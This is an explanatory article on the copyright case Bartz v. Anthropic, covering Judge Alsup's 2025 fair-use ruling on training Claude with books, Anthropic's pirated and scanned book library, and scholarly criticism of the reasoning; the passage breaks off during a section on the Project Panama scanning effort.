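# Bartz v. Anthropic: Judge Alsup's ruling that training Claude on books is fair use

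## The lawsuit, the copying and the law of fair use

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit that three American authors brought in 2024 against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, issued his *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) on 23 June 2025. He held that copying books to train the language models behind Claude was fair use, a defence in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that allows some copying without permission or payment. He also held that buying print books, cutting them up and scanning them was fair use, for a narrower reason, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent company library was not.

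The Authors Guild, a professional association of writers, disliked most of this, but its *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* called the ruling the first substantive decision on fair use and generative AI, meaning AI that produces new content. Because the ruling comes from a trial judge, it is persuasive authority, which other courts may follow but need not. The parties later settled for $1.5 billion, with final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page from Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms.

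### The authors and their complaint

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024. Bartz's novels include *The Lost Night* and *We Were Never Here*. Graeber's *The Breakthrough* is about cancer immunotherapy, and Johnson's *The Feather Thief* is about a natural-history heist. Nine of their books were eventually at issue. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2024), they accused Anthropic of building a business on stolen books and asked to represent everyone who owned a registered copyright in a book that Anthropic had used to train or develop its models.

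Outsiders knew little about Anthropic's training data at the time, so the authors relied on public information. A nonprofit called EleutherAI had published The Pile, a large collection of training text. It included Books3, which a developer named Shawn Presser had made by downloading all of a pirate site called Bibliotik. In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson had confirmed that the company used The Pile for Claude, and all three authors had books in Books3. From this they alleged that Anthropic had copied hundreds of thousands of books. Ten months later, the evidence before Alsup showed that it had copied more than seven million files.

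The authors said they had lost a sale for each book copied, as well as the fees for licensing their books for training. They also argued that Claude would flood the market for their work, and cited a man who had used Claude and ChatGPT to produce 97 books in under a year. In December 2024 they added two companies as plaintiffs, Andrea Bartz, Inc. and MJ + KJ, Inc., through which Bartz and Johnson market their books.

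Anthropic had planned to ask for dismissal, but instead asked Alsup to let it seek summary judgment on fair use early, before he decided whether the authors could represent a class. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, which a judge gives when the facts that matter are not in real dispute. A complete win would have ended the lawsuit before it grew to cover thousands of copyright owners, although it would have bound only the named plaintiffs. Alsup agreed to the request, and Anthropic filed its motion on 27 March 2025. Meta, which faced a similar suit from other authors, had filed much the same motion three days earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says ‘Fair Use’ Dooms Authors’ AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Bartz and the other plaintiffs opposed Anthropic's motion in April but did not file their own. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz book authors oppose Anthropic’s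 summary judgment motion on fair use* (2025) contrasts this with the Meta case, in which the plaintiffs did file one.

### How Anthropic got the books

In Alsup's account, the copying began in January or February 2021, within weeks of Anthropic's founding. Ben Mann, a co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were unauthorised copies. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million more files from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a much bigger pirate collection. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror, a copy of the pirate collection Z-Library.

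The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), which Alsup issued a month after the fair use ruling, describes the copying in more detail. Governments were closing the central pirate sites, so Mann downloaded LibGen through BitTorrent, a protocol for copying files directly from other people's machines. When he saw that the mirror was ready, he messaged his colleagues "just in time!", and one answered "zlibrary my beloved". Before downloading from the mirror in 2022, Anthropic's engineers compared its seven million files with the five million they already had, and took only those that LibGen lacked.

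The seven million files included multiple copies of the same titles. Anthropic had five pirated copies of Bartz's *The Herd*, for example. Its expert searched for 82 popular titles and found between 65 and 78 of them in each of the three collections. The company based its estimate of possible damages on five million distinct works.

Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but Alsup found that it preferred not to, and quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". Its staff later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated copies because of legal worries. Anthropic stopped training on them, which caused what employees called a "performance hit" to its models, but it kept the files.

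In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse and wrote to distributors and retailers instead. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors stripped the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them into one searchable PDF per book and threw the paper away. All nine of the authors' books were scanned this way, and six of them were also among the pirated copies.

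Anthropic kept both the pirated and the scanned files in a central library, which employees called a "research library" or "generalized data area". How Anthropic ran this library mattered as much in law as how it had filled it. Employees planned to "store everything forever" and saw "no compelling reason to delete a book", even if no model would ever train on it. Turvey testified that the company would use the collection for research or otherwise to inform its products. Anthropic built tools for searching the library, and hundreds of engineers had access, some of whom wanted to look up particular books.

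### From the library into a model

For each model, the engineers chose a "data mix" from the library and elsewhere. They tested the effect of using more, fewer or different books. Two models, for instance, trained on different subsets of the scanned books, each only a fraction of the total. Over time the engineers came to value books like the authors' most highly, for "good writing" of a kind that "an editor would approve of".

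A chosen book then went through four kinds of copying. An engineer copied the file from the library into the training set, which made a working copy. Headers, footers, page numbers and other text of little value were then removed to produce a cleaned copy. Next, a program tokenized the text by cutting it into tokens, which are short runs of characters, and replacing each with a number from a dictionary that Anthropic had made. Anthropic (2025), in its motion for summary judgment, put the average at roughly 1.3 tokens per word. The program copied this tokenized version repeatedly during training, and Anthropic said that even estimating the total number of copies would be impractical.

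During training, the model receives a passage with the continuation missing and predicts what comes next. The training process then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The weights start out random, but after training on trillions of tokens they capture how words relate to one another across the whole body of text, including how the meaning of "bank" differs beside "river" and beside "loan".

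The parties disagreed about the last kind of copy. The authors argued that a fully trained model contains "compressed" copies of the books it was trained on, because it has memorised them almost word for word and could reproduce them on request. According to one exhibit, the models "memorize[d] A LOT, like A LOT". Anthropic argued that the model does not store the training text, and that memorisation is a defect that makes a model worse at handling anything new. Alsup did not resolve the dispute. He assumed the authors were right and treated the working, cleaned, tokenized and compressed copies together as the training copies.

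The authors challenged what went into Anthropic's models. They did not claim that Claude had ever given anyone a copy or a close imitation of their books, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the user. Their lawyer told Alsup that theirs was "not an output copyright infringement" case.

### Exclusive rights and the fair use defence

Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives copyright owners several exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce the work, make derivative works such as translations and films, and distribute copies. The authors relied on reproduction alone and told Alsup that they were making no claim about derivative works. Their claim was still broad, because the reproduction right covers even copies that no reader will ever see. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, held in *Sega v.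 Accolade* (1992) that copying at an intermediate stage may infringe even when the finished product does not. Anthropic therefore needed a defence for each file in its library and each training copy.

Congress did not draw up a list of permitted copying. In section 107 it gave examples, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and told courts to consider four factors in every case:

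1. "the purpose and character of the use", including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. "the nature of the copyrighted work", where fiction gets more protection than fact and unpublished work more than published;
3. "the amount and substantiality of the portion used", measured against the whole work;
4. what the use does to the work's potential market, or to its value.

Judges weigh the factors together instead of counting them, and may consider other things as well. Much of the argument in AI cases is about the first factor, especially whether a use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. This weighs towards fair use. Pierre Leval, then a trial judge in New York, developed the idea in a 1990 law review article. A finding that a use is transformative also affects the third and fourth factors. Copying a whole book looks more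 reasonable if the new purpose requires all of it, and a product that does something quite different is less likely to replace sales of the book.

Fair use is a defence, so Anthropic had to prove it. The judge decides whether a given set of facts amounts to fair use, and a jury settles the facts if the parties dispute them. Summary judgment comes before any jury has sat, so Anthropic could win at that stage only if there was no genuine dispute about any material fact. A fact is material if it could change the outcome, and a dispute is genuine if the evidence would let a reasonable jury side with the party opposing the motion, in this case the authors. Where the evidence supported two readings, Alsup had to adopt the one that favoured them.

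Several passages in the ruling that look like findings of fact are assumptions Alsup made under this rule. He assumed, without finding, that the models had memorised the books, that Anthropic had chosen the books for their expressive quality, and that a market in training licences could develop. On licences, his account suggests that Turvey might have reached agreements had he kept talking to publishers. Anthropic said in its motion that it had explored licensing broadly, that none of the three authors' publishers had offered a licence, and that signing a million contracts would have taken more than 2.7 years at 1,000 a day, seven days a week. Alsup thought the record could support either account, so he assumed that the authors were right.

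Anthropic won summary judgment on training even though Alsup read the evidence in the authors' favour, so the holding does not depend on believing Anthropic about memorisation or licensing. He denied Anthropic's motion on the pirated library, which left the dispute over those copies to be decided at trial. Alsup remarked that if the authors had also moved for summary judgment, he would have had to read the evidence in Anthropic's favour on their motion.

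Alsup also held gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. The company had handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of various data mixes, then clawed it back in April 2025. Alsup observed that Anthropic needed nobody's permission to offer its own records in support of its own motion.

The Authors Guild objected that Alsup had insisted on hearing the motion before the parties had finished gathering evidence, especially on harm to the value of the authors' work. Anthropic had asked for the early ruling, and Alsup allowed it. He also assumed in the authors' favour that AI would produce an explosion of competing works, so more proof of this might have changed little. The objection has more force for harms that nobody had yet measured, because a judge can't draw inferences from sales figures that no one has collected.

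### Four precedents

Courts took their framework for analyzing fair use from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" without permission. A unanimous Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use, and reversed an appeals court that had put too much weight on the commercial motive. Justice David Souter asked whether the new work merely replaces the original or adds something with a further purpose. He then asked whether the amount taken was reasonable for that purpose. According to a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use* (2023), this framework stayed remarkably stable for nearly thirty years.

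The Google Books litigation is the closest older parallel to Anthropic's scanning. From 2004 several research universities let Google scan the books on their shelves, and in 2008 thirteen universities announced a shared digital repository called HathiTrust, as Anthropic (2025) recounted in a supplemental brief to Alsup. The Authors Guild sued both HathiTrust and Google, and lost both cases before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in New York. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) the court held that scanning whole books to make them searchable was transformative. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) Leval, by then an appeal judge, reached the same result for Google's search tool, which showed users short snippets. Google limited how much of any one book a user could see, which kept people from using the tool to read the book for free.

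*American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* is about photocopying at an oil company. The plaintiffs were 83 publishers of scientific and technical journals, according to Stanford's *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*. Texaco employed 400 to 500 research scientists, and to save expense the two sides agreed to examine one chosen at random, Donald Chickering. The publishers picked eight photocopied articles from his files, all from the *Journal of Catalysis* (appeal opinion, reproduced by vLex). Leval, who tried the case in 1992, held that the copying was not fair use, and the Second Circuit affirmed. Alsup was interested in where the copies were kept. Texaco had paid for the journals in its central library, but its scientists kept photocopies in personal collections at their desks, and those copies infringed. A scientist might also take a copy into the laboratory to work from, which could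 plausibly have been fair use but rarely happened.

*Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a silkscreen portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation had licensed the silkscreen, *Orange Prince*, to the magazine publisher Condé Nast. The Supreme Court's majority accepted that Warhol had given the image a different look and meaning, but it still found that the first factor went against the foundation, because the photograph and the silkscreen both served to illustrate a magazine about Prince. The Court ruled only on that licence and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been free to create, show or sell the original pictures. Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS to Warhol Foundation* quotes the Court's explanation that copying "may be fair when used for one purpose but not another".

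### One use or several

The four factors apply to a "use", so Alsup first had to decide what Anthropic had used the books for, and all three of his holdings depend on his answer. If training was the only use, a finding that it was transformative would also excuse the downloads, the scans and the library. Otherwise, each use needed its own justification.

Anthropic said it had made only one use of the books, copying them "solely as a back-end step, invisible to the public", on the way to building a language model. Its motion cited a long line of decisions in which courts had let a company copy entire works behind the scenes to make something new, such as image search engines, a plagiarism checker and video games that ran on a rival's console. It argued that how it had obtained the books was irrelevant. The authors said there were at least two uses, because Anthropic had first built a vast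 library of potentially useful material and then trained particular models on changing selections from it. They also argued that scanning print books was a separate infringement.

At the hearing in May 2025, Anthropic relied on the Google Books cases. Alsup asked its lawyers whether the judges in those cases had expressly held that the original scanning was fair use, and whether the parties had argued the point. Anthropic answered yes to both in its supplemental brief. The Authors Guild had repeatedly told the Second Circuit to examine the first act of copying separately from the search tool. In the HathiTrust case, the Guild had even compared the libraries to users of Napster, the music-sharing service, because they received free digital copies that they would otherwise have had to buy. The judges rejected the argument. Leval wrote of making a digital copy "for the purpose of enabling a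 search", and treated the copying and the search as a single transformative undertaking. This was Anthropic's strongest authority, because if the legality of Google's scans depended on what Google did with them afterwards, the same was arguably true of Anthropic's downloads.

Alsup began with *Warhol*, which he read as requiring a judge to ask first whether someone has used a work in more than one way, and then to evaluate each use separately. The test is objective, so the copier's intent matters only as evidence of what the copier did with the work. A judge should also define each use narrowly enough that a fair one does not "swallow" an infringing one. Sometimes this still leaves a single use. In the Ninth Circuit case *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), Google had made thumbnails of images on the web and put them straight into its search engine, where they served only to point users to the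 originals. Alsup read the Google Books cases as involving several uses, because the scans went into a search tool, editions for readers with print disabilities and backups of the paper books.

Anthropic had trained on only some of the pirated books but had kept all of them, including those its engineers had decided never to train on, or never to train on again. From these facts, Judge Alsup concluded that building a library for whatever might prove useful was a use in itself, and that training was a further use of the books in it.

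Alsup's precedent for dividing up one company's copies in this way was *Texaco*. Anthropic argued that the case was different because the disputed photocopies had stayed at the scientists' desks, where they served the same purpose as the journals in the library, whereas Anthropic had used its copies to train models. Alsup called this "a fast glide over thin ice". Some of Anthropic's copies were never used for training either, and it kept its library after the training was over, while Texaco had at least paid for its library copies.

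Alsup still had to explain why the Google Books judges had not split the copying as he did. He pointed to the facts that the university libraries already held authorised copies and that every scan went directly into a specific use that the court found fair. *Sega* fitted the same pattern, because the defendant had bought the game cartridges and copied them solely to find out how to make compatible games, so there was only one use to judge. Anthropic was right that Leval judged the scanning by its purpose, but that approach suited Google because it had no stockpile of scans without a set purpose. The distinction seems sound if Anthropic's library was in fact general-purpose.

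Anthropic's lawyers had made that proviso hard to contest by conceding at the hearing that a person who keeps pirated copies for other purposes cannot use a fair use to excuse the piracy. The dispute then came down to what else the library was for. When the authors asked during the exchange of evidence, Anthropic declined to say, objecting that a request about copies made for anything beyond commercially released models was too broad. Anthropic had the burden of proof, so its refusal to answer helped the authors. The company tried to reopen the point in August 2025, arguing in its *Reply ISO Motion Permitting Interlocutory Appeal* (2025) that Alsup had "manifestly failed to consider material facts" when he found that such a library existed and that the company used it. A firm that downloaded pirated books, trained on them at once and deleted them would be in a different position, which Alsup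 addressed only in passing.

The Authors Guild had a different complaint about Alsup's use of *Warhol*. In that decision, the Supreme Court had told judges to treat transformation as a matter of degree and to weigh it against the commercial character of a use. The Guild thought Alsup had neglected this when he ruled on training. Its criticism does not challenge his decision to analyze each use separately, which the Guild had no reason to oppose because it exposed Anthropic to liability for the pirated library.

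Treating training as a separate use also helped Anthropic, because the pirated origin of a book then did not count against the training copies made from it. Alsup applied the four factors separately to the training copies, the scanned books and the pirated books in the library. He denied Anthropic summary judgment on the copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, and decided nothing further about them, because the record contained too little information.

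## Copies made to train Claude: why the judge found fair use

Alsup decided that three of the four fair use factors favoured Anthropic on the training copies and only the nature of the books counted against it. His reasoning on these copies takes up fewer than ten of the 32 pages in the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Much of the criticism since has been about steps he covered briefly or left out.

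### The purpose of the copying

Anthropic copied the books to map the statistical relationships between fragments of text, so that a finished model could take in new text and return new text as if a person were reading and replying. Under the first factor, Alsup called this purpose transformative, "spectacularly so". The authors made three arguments against that conclusion.

The authors first argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to teach someone to read and write, so they should be able to exclude Anthropic from doing it. Alsup accepted their comparison, and critics have since attacked him for likening a model to a human reader, but he drew the opposite conclusion from it. Copyright doesn't let authors stop anyone from learning from their books. A reader may have to pay to get a text, but Alsup thought it "unthinkable" to charge again each time the reader rereads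 it, remembers it or draws on it to write something new.

The authors also argued that Anthropic trained its models to memorise the creative elements of their books, not just the elements copyright does not protect. Alsup thought this was the same argument as before. Claude had not given the public any book's creative elements, or even one author's recognisable style. He left open whether copyright protects style at all. Claude did produce grammar, composition and style distilled from thousands of works. He imagined a person who reads all the modern classics, memorises them and then writes in a blend of their best prose. That person would not infringe copyright, he said, because section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes methods, concepts and principles from protection. He cited older decisions on stock storytelling devices, user-friendly software design and chord progressions.

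Their last argument was that computers should not be allowed to do what people do. They cited an earlier ruling against Ross Intelligence, a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. Alsup answered that Ross's tool wrote nothing new and did the same job as its rival's. An appeals court upheld the Ross ruling in September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) likewise stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly. Alsup saw a closer parallel in *White v. West Publishing* (2014), where Judge Jed Rakoff had found fair use. That case was about lawyers' briefs in searchable databases, so it supports Alsup less than he suggested when he described its facts as much like those of an AI tool that answers legal prompts with new writing.

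Alsup rejected all three arguments and called the training "quintessentially transformative". He compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer, and wrote that they had trained on books "to turn a hard corner and create something different".

Alsup reached this conclusion while assuming that the models had memorised the books. The assumption did not change the result because the first fair use factor concerns a copy's purpose. In his view, a copy inside the model helps to produce new text, just as the tokenized copies do. If training reasonably required that copy, the copy shared training's purpose. He compared the software that filters Claude's output to Google's limits on snippets from books.

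That part of his reasoning depends on how Anthropic runs Claude. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on a filter in the same way, because anyone can run the model without one. Alsup said that the authors could bring a different case if Claude's output ever infringed. Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet, two law professors who support his ruling, went further in an April 2026 brief in a music publishers' suit against Anthropic (Copyright Law Professors, 2026). They argued that *Warhol* requires a court to treat any infringing output as a separate use, so it would not undo the finding that training is fair use.

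### Whole books, in very large numbers

The second factor favored the authors. Anthropic accepted that all their books, including the non-fiction, contained creative expression, and Alsup assumed that the company had chosen them for that quality. But he thought the factor could decide little by itself, and wrote that its main function is to help a judge assess the other factors, for example by showing how far the new use differs in nature from the original work.

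The third factor is how much of a work was copied. Anthropic copied entire books, which usually weighs against fair use. But Alsup followed Leval's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google*, which puts less weight on how much is copied than on how much the public can then read in place of the original. Since the authors did not claim that readers could get any of their text from Claude, he considered the copying "especially reasonable".

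Alsup conceded that the authors had a stronger point about need. Under *Warhol*, borrowing is easier to justify the more the copier needs that particular work, as a parody needs the song it mocks. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models on other books or on none, though it would have had to spend more on staff writers to produce examples of good prose, engineers to improve bad examples, and electricity for extra rounds of training. Anthropic therefore needed what Alsup called "a particularly compelling justification".

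Alsup thought the volume of text needed for training was a good enough reason for the copying. The test is whether copying was reasonably necessary for its purpose, which is a lower standard than strict necessity. Copying can meet it even when the purpose could be achieved another way, if the copier has good enough reasons. Both sides agreed that each model needed billions of words. Training only on books would have required millions of books, and training mostly on other text would still have required hundreds of thousands. The authors replied that if Anthropic could manage with the smaller number, it could manage with no books, or at least without theirs. Alsup thought this confused reasonable necessity with strict necessity. If it was reasonable to use so many works, using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next".

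This is a good answer to the argument that Claude would be no worse without one particular book. Every author could truthfully say that, and if it were enough to win, Anthropic would have no books left to train on. The answer works less well against the claim that Anthropic did not need books at all, which Alsup had accepted for the purposes of the motion. The remaining justification is that books made the models better for less money. The authors could reply that such a saving is a reason to buy a licence, which is an argument about the fourth factor.

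### Competing works and lost fees

The fourth factor counts against fair use when the copies replace ones that the owner sells or could readily sell. The authors conceded that training had not given the public any copies or close imitations of their books. They claimed two other kinds of harm, and Alsup assumed that their account of the facts was correct.

The first was competition. The authors predicted an explosion of new works, such as other summaries of the events in their non-fiction and other compelling stories that would compete with their novels. Alsup replied that this was like complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to an explosion of competing works. Citing *Sega*, he said that the Copyright Act exists to advance original writing, not to protect authors from competition. Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" when he ruled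 in the Meta case.

The other harm the authors alleged was the loss of licence fees. They said Anthropic's copying undercut an emerging market in permissions for AI training. Anthropic said that making so many deals would cost more than the books were worth to it. Alsup assumed that "a market could develop", but held that it was not one "the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". The authors had cited cases in which courts counted lost fees, including *Texaco* and a dispute over an artist's work that appeared in a television show. He said these cases were different because each owner had lost something the Act protects.

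When he weighed the factors together, Alsup wrote that the technology was "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". The Authors Guild objected that he declared the use transformative with little explanation and then dismissed the other factors because of it, although *Warhol* warns against doing that.

The order gives some support to this complaint. Section 107 requires judges to consider whether a use is commercial, and Anthropic was earning more than a billion dollars a year from Claude. Alsup discussed Anthropic's commercial status when he ruled on the scanned books, but did not mention it in his analysis of the training copies. His answer about need under the third factor also relies on the purpose he had already approved. But his answer about competing works rests on a rule that copyright does not protect authors from lawful competition, which would apply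 whether or not training was transformative.

### Objections to comparing a model with a reader

In *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, the Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for copyright owners, collects objections to the comparison from scholars, artists and the US Copyright Office, the government body that registers copyrights and advises Congress. The title comes from the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who called it "cartoonishly simple" to compare neural networks with people.

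The most important legal objection is that reading a book does not involve copying it. The exclusive rights in section 106 do not cover reading, so no one needs a defence for it. Training needs one because it involves making many complete copies. The Copyright Office, in its 2025 report on AI training, said that people keep "only imperfect impressions" of what they read, whereas a developer makes perfect copies and can analyse them almost instantly. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the Office's objection as one of precision, speed and scale.

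Robert Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, argued that those differences should matter to a judge because the exclusive rights assume that people can remember and process only so much. That limit made it safe for lawmakers to leave reading unregulated. Machines do not have it, so a freedom designed for readers may not suit them. Brauneis added that processing a book is quite unlike reading one because a computer takes no pleasure in a work and has no aesthetic response to it.

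Courts have been wary of similar comparisons before, as Bruni (2026) pointed out in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*. MP3.com bought thousands of CDs and copied them to its servers so that people who already owned the same discs could listen online. It argued that it was only helping customers play their own music somewhere else. In 2000, a court in New York held that MP3.com had infringed copyright because it had made new copies. In 2018, the Second Circuit used similar reasoning against ReDigi, an online marketplace for second-hand music files.

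Some defenders of AI training reply that the law should not count these copies at all. Foundation for American Innovation's *Promote the Progress* (2025) argues that copyright should not govern learning "by brains or machines", and proposes that the law regulate what a model produces and leave its training alone. Alsup did not go that far. He agreed that Anthropic needed a defence for the training copies, and used the comparison with a reader to show that authors have no right to control learning as such. This makes the objection less damaging. MP3.com's copies also delivered the same songs to listeners, whereas the authors did not allege that Claude delivered their books to anyone. Still, the comparison does not show that someone may make copies in order to learn, and for that Alsup had to rely on the rest of his analysis.

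A different objection is that people pay to learn. They buy books and tickets, and their taxes support libraries and schools. The Copyright Office said that a student could not copy every book in a library to educate themselves and call it fair use. David Atkinson (2026), in *Unfair Learning*, argued that every argument for letting AI companies copy freely applies at least as well to individuals, so nobody would need to pay for almost any copyrighted work again. University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can’t You?* gives a plain-language version of the argument. People forget most of what they read, which makes their own writing more original, and they can't write hundreds of novels a minute, so a legal argument that allows a machine to copy should apply even more strongly to a person.

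Alsup answered most of this. He said that readers may have to pay to obtain a text, and he refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, which is much like the library the Copyright Office's student wanted. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology news site Techdirt, defended the ruling on training. According to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), Alsup was right that a model learns from past works as people do, without replacing them, and right to emphasize transformation.

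One version of the objection still holds. In the 2025 law journal version of the article, Brauneis noted that copyright has no blanket exemption for copying works to educate human authors, even though what those authors go on to write is usually not substantially similar to those works. So copying to learn can infringe even when nothing the learner later writes does. Alsup relied on the absence of infringing output under three of the four factors, but the comparison with human education does not support giving it so much weight.

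The Copyright Alliance quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a former executive at the AI company Stability AI, who argues that writers have always published knowing and accepting that other people would learn from their work, but never agreed to let machines learn from it and then compete with them at scale. This argument has some force as a matter of fairness, but it is harder to use in law because fair use has never depended on what authors expected when they published. For example, the people who wrote the older books that Google scanned had not expected a search engine either.

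### Transformation without the comparison

Alsup's conclusion might stand even if a higher court rejected the comparison with a reader. Lee, who teaches law at Santa Clara University, offers a defence that doesn't depend on whether AI learns as a person does. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025) argues from the history of the field that the purpose of training is to research and build new AI. Researchers made little progress for decades, until they found that much more training material, together with more computing power and bigger models, produced much better systems. On Lee's account, developers copy books because that is how they build the new technology. Lee (2025) told the US Senate in July of that year that Alsup and Chhabria had both judged the purpose correctly. He and Tushnet (2025), along with Pamela Samuelson, Matthew Sag and Christopher Sprigman, also argued to the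 appeals court in the Ross case that training is fair use, in *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*.

Copyhype's *Not That Kind of Transformation* (2025) objects to any argument of this kind. It argues that a use is transformative in copyright law only if it relates back to the original work, even though AI may well transform society. A parody comments on the original song, and Google's search tool provided information about what was in a book. A language model trained on *The Feather Thief* neither comments on the book nor provides information about what is in it.

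That fairly describes the clearest cases, but not all of them. The defendant in *Sega* copied game code to make its own games, which did not comment on Sega's games or point anyone to them. Under *Warhol*, a use that does not target the original can also be fair if the copier has a good enough reason for borrowing. Alsup addressed that requirement when he discussed need under the third factor. If his answer there is weak, Copyhype's objection is much stronger.

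In *Sega*, the copier wanted the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect, and copied the rest only to reach them. This may not be true of the copies made to train Claude. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey applied the *Sega* idea to AI in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. In *Fair Learning*, they argued that developers train a system on text so that it learns how people put words together in ordinary conversation, not because a particular author's prose is expressive. Alsup could not use this argument because he had assumed that Anthropic did want the books for their expression.

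Later research suggests that his assumption was realistic. Bruni cites an October 2025 experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, who asked AI models and writers with postgraduate training to imitate well-known authors in short passages. When the models were given only a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. After the researchers trained the models further on an author's complete works, both expert and lay readers preferred the AI versions for both style and overall quality. The experiment shows that a model can learn something valuable from an author's expression, which makes it harder to describe training as a search for neutral facts about language. It does not show how much Bartz's novels contributed to Claude, because Anthropic trained on a vast mixture of texts rather than on one author at a time.

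The holding therefore depends on the difference between a book's purpose and a model's, and so on how broadly a judge describes the model's purpose. Alsup described it as generating new text, which covers translating a letter and explaining a contract as well as writing a thriller. A general tool has a very different purpose from a novel, but the two overlap somewhat if the tool's purpose includes producing fiction for people who want something to read. In the Ross appeal, a brief from the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and groups representing writers argued that Alsup and Chhabria had both misapplied *Warhol*, under which a commercial use with substantially the same purpose as the original counts heavily against fair use. The Supreme Court examined a single magazine licence in *Warhol*, whereas Claude has many uses, which Alsup did not separate because the authors had challenged only the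 training.

### Whether the licensing argument is circular

Every unlicensed copy costs the owner a fee that the copier might have paid. If courts counted every such fee as harm, the fourth factor would go against every defendant, including a critic who quotes a few lines in a review. The Second Circuit tried to prevent this in *Texaco* by counting only lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It counted the publishers' lost fees because companies could already buy photocopying permissions through the Copyright Clearance Center. A dissenting judge thought even this reasoning was circular, since Texaco owed a fee only if its copying was not fair use.

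Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop, which would seem to bring it within the *Texaco* test. He then excluded the lost fees because a copyright owner cannot expect to control a fair use. But the fourth factor is supposed to help decide whether training is a fair use, so he appears to have assumed the conclusion. The Authors Guild said he had not explained why he could take this market away from authors. Bruni argued that Alsup and Chhabria, who also refused to count lost licence fees, had both repeated a version of the circularity they wanted to avoid. In Bruni's view, they had merged the fourth factor into the first by treating transformation as a stand-in for fair use.

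The defenders reply that counting the fees is circular too. A lost fee is a harm only if the owner had a right to charge it, which again depends on whether the use is fair. For that reason, courts since *Texaco* have usually refused to count the fees when they had already found that the use was of a permissible kind, including in cases about image search, Google Books and software that let people play PlayStation games on other machines. Otherwise an owner could block any new use by offering to sell a licence for it.

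Alsup's argument can be read in a way that isn't circular. A judge can decide under the first factor that training has a different purpose from the book without considering licence fees. If copyright owners have no claim to markets for uses that are transformative in this sense, the judge can disregard the lost fees without having assumed the final answer. But on this reading, the fourth factor no longer provides an independent check on the first where licensing is concerned. Everything then depends on the finding of transformation, which is what the Authors Guild complained about.

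Several critics say that Alsup was also out of date in describing the market as one that "could develop". The Authors Guild and the AI Coalition for Data Integrity both maintain that developers already buy training licences. *Position* (2026), a paper for machine-learning researchers, distinguishes the Google Books cases on this ground, since they came before any such market existed. Alsup himself noted that another large technology company had signed a deal with a major publisher soon after Turvey let his own talks lapse. More evidence of deals would not have changed his ruling, because he had assumed in the authors' favour that a market could develop and held that they had no right to it. Such evidence would matter to a higher court that disagreed with him about the right. Even then, deals would not prove that the law requires licences, since a company may buy one to avoid a lawsuit or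 to get cleaner files.

The ruling would have been easier to defend if Alsup had called the fourth factor neutral for the training copies. He said it favoured Anthropic, although he had assumed both an explosion of competing works and the loss of licence fees. For the scanned books, he assumed that Anthropic's copying had lost the authors some sales of digital editions, held that they had no right to those sales either, and called the factor neutral. The same approach to the training copies would have left two factors for Anthropic, one against and one neutral, the same tally on which he found the scanning fair.

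## Bought books cut up and scanned: why the judge found fair use

Anthropic bought the print books it scanned, but the authors objected that it had no permission to turn them into digital files. Alsup held that this format change was fair use, for reasons that depend on what Anthropic did with each book and each file.

### Project Panama

Anthropic called the scanning Project Panama. Documents made public in January 2026 describe a plan to "destructively scan all the books in the world". The plan also includes the line "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reproduces both quotations from the Washington Post, which broke the story. According to Harici's *Project Panama*, the company spent tens of millions of dollars over about a year buying millions of books and taking them apart. These rough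 figures imply a cost of between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars per book, including scanning.

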